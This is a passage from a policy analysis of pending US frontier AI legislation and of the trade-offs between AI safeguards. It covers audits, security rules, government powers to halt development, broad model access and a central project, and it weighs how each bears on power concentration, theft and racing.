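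*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By early December there was no public sign of either. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) explains that if the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it has to start again, and that Democrats will then control the committee responsible for it. That change need not end the bill's chances, since one of its main authors, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat.

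Passing the bill could also remove existing protections. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter. A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but if a later administration enforced it weakly, the states could no longer compensate with their own laws.

### Where the safeguards conflict

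The ratings below are judgments about what each measure would mainly do if it worked roughly as intended.

| Safeguard | Abrupt speed-up | Concentrated power | Theft | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, audits and embedded evaluators | Helps | Helps | Harms | Unclear |
| Strict security | Unclear | Harms | Helps | Helps |
| Verified international limits on pace | Helps | Unclear | Unclear | Helps |
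| Government power to halt development | Helps | Harms | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rules on what AI may help with | Unclear | Helps | Helps | Unclear |
| Wide access to the best models | Harms | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| One central project | Unclear | Harms | Unclear | Unclear |

Outside evaluators increase the risk of model theft because a spy could bribe or hack them. The increase should be small, because a team like METR's needs only a few people, and they can often work on the company's own machines without copying the weights.

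A more serious problem with strict security is that secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice or report misuse. Auditors with security clearances can solve part of this problem by publishing their conclusions but not their evidence. The public then has to trust the auditors, and if the government grants the clearances, it can exclude people who might expose its own misconduct. Giving courts or an opposition party a say in who gets a clearance would make it harder for the government to do this.

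Wide access gives dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. If the model can do AI research, wide access also lets many developers accelerate at the same time, which leaves everyone less time to adapt. The leader has less time for safety work because rivals catch up sooner, and more users mean more chances to distil the model. Publishing the weights is the most extreme form of wide access, because a developer can't recall them if it later finds a danger. A developer can more easily withdraw access through its own servers, but that makes such access a weaker check on the developer.

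A central project concentrates power because it removes the competitors that a government or the public could turn to. Independent oversight would help only if the project's leaders could not dismiss the overseers.

Powers to halt development are the most open to political abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that under badly designed rules a government could slow research at every company except a favoured one. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Once research has sped up, even a short suspension could decide who leads, and a later court ruling in the company's favour could not restore the lost progress.

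Fathom thinks the government should be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. These milder measures could make a full suspension less likely, but they would also give officials more chances to favour one company. Lawmakers could limit favouritism by requiring officials to apply the same published criteria to every developer, requiring a judge to review any suspension within days, and having suspensions expire unless the government renews them with new evidence.
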